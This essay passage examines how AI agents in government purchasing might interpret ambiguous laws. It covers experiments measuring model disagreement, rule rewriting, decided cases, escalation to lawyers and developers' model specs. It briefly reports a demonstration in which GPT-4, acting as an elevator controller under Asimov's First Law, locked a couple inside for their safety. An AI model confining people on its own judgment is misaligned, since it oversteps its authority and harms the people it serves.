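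The official interpreter may work for the agent's principal. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. If government agents had to follow that office's opinions, the White House could end their refusal to do something just by obtaining a new opinion. The 2002 interrogation memo is a warning of how this could happen. If the agents could reject such opinions, a statute requiring the government to use those agents might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this constitutional question but do not answer it.

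An interpreter outside the principal's control would be safer. Federal officials who certify payments can be personally liable for illegal ones, and a statute lets them first ask for a decision from the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office in the legislative branch. The Justice Department denies that these decisions bind the executive branch, but the arrangement shows that an official can get an answer in advance from someone who does not share the spending agency's interest in making the payment.

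Courts can also reject official readings. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. An agent that follows its agency's reading of a statute can therefore be predictable and still break the law. The agent also has no ruling to follow on a question until someone asks the legal office about it.

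### One method for every rule

Where no official has ruled, the agency could prescribe a method of interpretation. A textualist asks what the words of a law meant to a reasonable reader, and a purposivist asks what the law was meant to achieve. Kolt and colleagues write that designers of law-abiding systems have to choose between such methods. Under the rule against splitting, a textualist agent would probably ask about motive and a purposivist one about lost competition.

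People who interpret a law by the same method can still disagree about what it means. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether a ban on firing people because of their sex protects gay and transgender employees. The majority and the dissenters relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words but reached opposite results.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment on whether a prescribed method makes language models agree. It starts from Constitutional AI, a training technique that Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a randomly chosen principle, and revises it, and the developer trains a model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and judges which better fits a principle, and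 those judgments guide a further round of training.

The researchers compare writing the principles to legislation, judging answers against them to adjudication, and training a model on the judgments to enforcement. But a legal system constrains interpretation in ways that the training process mostly does not. Legislatures leave records of what they meant, agencies clarify vague statutes, and courts follow precedent and strike down laws that are too vague to apply.

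In one demonstration, the researchers had GPT-4 play the controller of an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. After learning of a deadly virus and a lockdown, the model locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

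### Measuring disagreement among interpreters

The experiment measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose five models judge whether the agency may place the freezer orders separately. If all five agree, the entropy is 0. If they split four to one, it is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72, and if they split three to two, it is about 0.97. The maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1, when the interpreters split evenly, so a single dissenter among five brings the entropy most of the way to its maximum.

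The five judges were mid-sized open models: two from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from Google's Gemma family and one of Meta's Llama models. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and took 5,000 real chatbot conversations from a public collection. To save computing time, they tested all 56 rules on only 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts on compliance were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one on recognizing a right to universal equality and the other on showing a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the verdicts were not unanimous in more than 85%.

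The researchers then tested the five rules that had divided the models most on all 5,000 conversations. The models judged each conversation once without instructions on method and once under each of twelve methods. One was a narrow reading modeled on textualism, and another was a broad reading modeled on purposivism. The other ten came from the canons that lawyers use to interpret statutes.

Prescribing a method usually increased agreement. For all five rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many methods increased agreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average, although most leaned toward narrow ones on certain rules, including one about offending non-Western traditions.

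Allowing fewer interpretive methods can increase disagreement even if the models apply them correctly, although the researchers reason that it should not. If ten methods permit an order and two forbid it, allowing only one method from each side turns a ten-to-two split into an even one. Requiring a single method would produce full agreement if every model applied it in the same way, but the models in the experiment did not. Even full agreement could be on the wrong answer, since a narrow method and a broad one might each lead all the models to agree, but on opposite conclusions.

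The results are only indirect evidence about legal readings. The 56 rules were a developer's principles, not statutes, and "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" is much vaguer than a $10,000 limit. The panel experiment also measured how much different models disagreed with each other, whereas a reading is unstable when one model interprets the same law in different ways. The results bear most directly on an agency that changes suppliers. If it tells both the old model and the new one how to interpret its rules, the switch will probably change fewer decisions.

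### Rewriting the rule

A second experiment in the same paper changed the rules but kept the methods the same. One Qwen model acted as twelve interpreters by applying each of the twelve methods in turn, and the researchers picked the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. For each rule, they gave a smaller model three disputed conversations and had it propose ten new wordings. They kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when improvements became negligible. In another version, they trained the smaller model by rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and penalizing it for large edits.

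On the 5,000 test conversations, the five original rules had average entropies between 0.27 and 0.41. The best revisions lowered these to between 0.02 and 0.10. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and the researchers chose revisions that most of the seven thought had not substantially changed the meaning.

A lawyer might object to how one rule was revised. It originally required that a response "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, but the revised version requires only that a response not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe complies with the second version but arguably not with the first. Some of the new agreement may therefore have come from requiring less of the model, which changes the rule rather than clarifying it. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not guarantee fidelity to what the rule's author intended.

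This is not much of an obstacle for an agency with its own purchasing manual, because the agency can revise it. It could replace the words "to avoid" with a provision that orders placed within thirty days of each other for equipment that works together count as one purchase. Some departments would wait until the thirty-first day to get around the rule, but Birch could apply the test with a calendar, and the agent would not have to work out anyone's motive. Neither the agency nor the developer may revise a statute this way, and an agent trained on a developer's tidier version of an act of Congress would be obeying a law that Congress never passed.

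### Learning from decided cases

Rewriting a rule makes it more precise in the abstract. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) recommends also giving models decided cases. A model instructed to be "just" has to draw the word's meaning from its training text, and nobody can predict what that meaning will be. Judges reduce a similar problem with broad legal language by looking at how earlier courts applied the words.

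Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington that tries to build such a body of cases for AI. The researchers began with questions posted on a legal advice forum, including one about a legal strategy for a mobile game company. They asked legal experts how an AI system should respond and what facts would change their view. One such fact was that many of the game's players were minors. A language model then created versions of each case with the important facts changed, and members of the public judged the possible responses. When Caputo wrote the account, first drafted in 2024, nobody had used the cases to train a model.

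An agency could build a collection like this from its old purchasing files. Its auditors might decide fifty pairs of orders, then decide them again with one fact changed, such as the number of days between the orders or whether the department already knew about its second need. If their answers changed with the department's knowledge but never with the number of days, the agent and its suppliers would learn which fact mattered. Birch could look for the decided pair most like its own. If the agent relied on a different pair, Birch could explain why that pair was a worse match.

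The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless more, so a collection of cases is not enough to show which similarities matter. Caputo concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the cases to a new one. Caputo proposes combining the cases with general principles, so that the principles explain the cases and the cases give the principles content.

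He also draws on Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same result for different reasons. An auditor who cares about motive and one who cares about competition can both condemn the copier billed in halves. So a collection of cases is easier to agree on than a principle, but it will help least in a new case where the two auditors' reasons support different results, as they may for the freezer. It is unclear whether decided cases would make a model's readings more stable, because the experiments so far conflict on how much precedent influences models at all.

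### Asking a person

Kolt and colleagues note that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires an agent to ask its principal for clarification. An AI agent could have the same duty whenever the law is in doubt. An agent that is confident in a wrong reading will not ask, so its designer could have it check whether its own readings of the law disagree instead of relying on its confidence.

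Suppose the agent considers every legal question three times, with the file arranged differently each time, and consults a lawyer unless all three answers match. An agency might have 10,000 legal questions a year, in the same mix as in the earlier illustration (2% hard, with a 70% chance of the usual answer, and the rest easy, with a 99.9% chance). If the three readings are independent, the agent will refer about 126 hard questions and 29 easy ones a year, or roughly three a week. It will give the less usual answer without consulting a lawyer about five times a year, compared with about 70 if it considered each question once and never consulted a lawyer.

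That is a large gain for a few hours of a lawyer's time, and an agency could do it with existing models. But the check would catch nothing if the agent always gave the same wrong answer. The readings would also agree more often than the calculation assumes if every arrangement of the file favored the same side.

The person who answers the agent's legal questions should not belong to the department that wants the equipment. Lawyers disagree with one another, as purchasing officers do, so two suppliers might get opposite answers. The agency should therefore publish each answer and have the agent follow it, so that only the first supplier with a given question faces any uncertainty. Asking is much less useful when there is no time to wait for an answer, as for an autonomous weapon under attack.

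### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules for their models offer less guidance on doubtful law than one might expect. The blogger thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the spec ranked its general instruction to obey the law above any instruction from a developer or user. Kolt and colleagues complain that OpenAI's guidance on interpreting a principle like fairness consists of a few short scenarios.

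According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents in September 2025. An agent should stay within the scope of action the user has agreed to, prefer reversible steps, and disclose irreversible ones. Preferring reversible steps makes sense when the law is in doubt, because an agency can cancel a tender more easily than it can return a freezer it has bought. The notes list further revisions up to August 18, 2026, on subjects including teenagers, mental health and false premises in users' questions, but none of the changes they describe concerns a law with two plausible readings.

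The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It asks Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, which includes following relevant laws and standards. It also warns Claude against motivated reasoning toward conclusions that would let it finish a task, and asks for particular care before concluding that a safeguard or boundary does not apply. These warnings address the danger that an agent will talk itself into a permissive reading. But in a case like the freezer's, where an honest reader could reach either conclusion, the constitution leaves the answer to Claude.

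Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported, the draft would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, though Microsoft had not yet used it in training. An agent under this code would still have to decide whether placing two orders for related equipment is a way around the bidding rule.

These documents mostly adopt the agent's own judgment as the standard, with cautions about how to exercise it. That is understandable, since the companies write one set of rules for customers in every country and line of work. Any more definite standard has to come from the customer, and many customers may not realize this.

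### Who should choose the standard

If nobody else chooses which reading of the law binds an agent, the developer does so through training. In their report on the workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many legal rules divide benefits between groups such as consumers and corporations, and that whoever designs an agent's method of interpretation decides how those tradeoffs are resolved, automatically and on a large scale. A developer that picked one method for every customer would also create the legal monoculture that Kolt fears.

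Greater openness would help. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to being open about significant changes it makes to its consumer products because of local laws. That commitment covers ChatGPT and similar products, but not obviously an agency's purchasing agent. Kolt and colleagues would go further and give outsiders access to the specifications and instructions that developers actually use, and to developers' decisions about which law applies. With that information, Birch could at least find out what standard the agent was supposed to follow.

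Developers could also ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI constitution, and the resulting constitution had 75 principles. Caputo welcomes the experiment but objects that the majority's principles would also govern people who had rejected them. A simpler objection to using this method for legal interpretation is that the public already has legislatures and courts to decide what its laws require, and a thousand volunteers have no authority to revise those decisions.

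The principal knows its own work best and also has the strongest reason to choose a bad reading of the law. A furniture company may interpret its own bidding policy however it likes, but it should not be able to choose how its agent reads a law that protects other people from it, such as one against discrimination. Nor should a department that wants to avoid a tender be able to choose how its agent reads the rules requiring one.

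The legislature is therefore the best body to choose the standard for public agents, and it could combine several. It could require an agent to follow binding court decisions first, then published rulings from an office that the agent's users do not control, and then the closest decided case. If none of these settled the question, the agent would refer it to that office and, if it could not wait for an answer, apply a default that the legislature had set for that kind of law. The office could use predictions of court decisions to help write its rulings. The agent would still have to judge which ruling applied and when to ask, but this judgment would be narrower, and Birch could check it against a published text.

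A federal statute of this kind would have to overcome the constitutional doubt about the president's power to interpret the law. A state legislature that regulated its own agencies' purchasing would not face that question. Purchasing is a good place to start because the sums are small, the agencies can rewrite many of their own rules, and a mistaken refusal usually causes a delay of no more than a few weeks.
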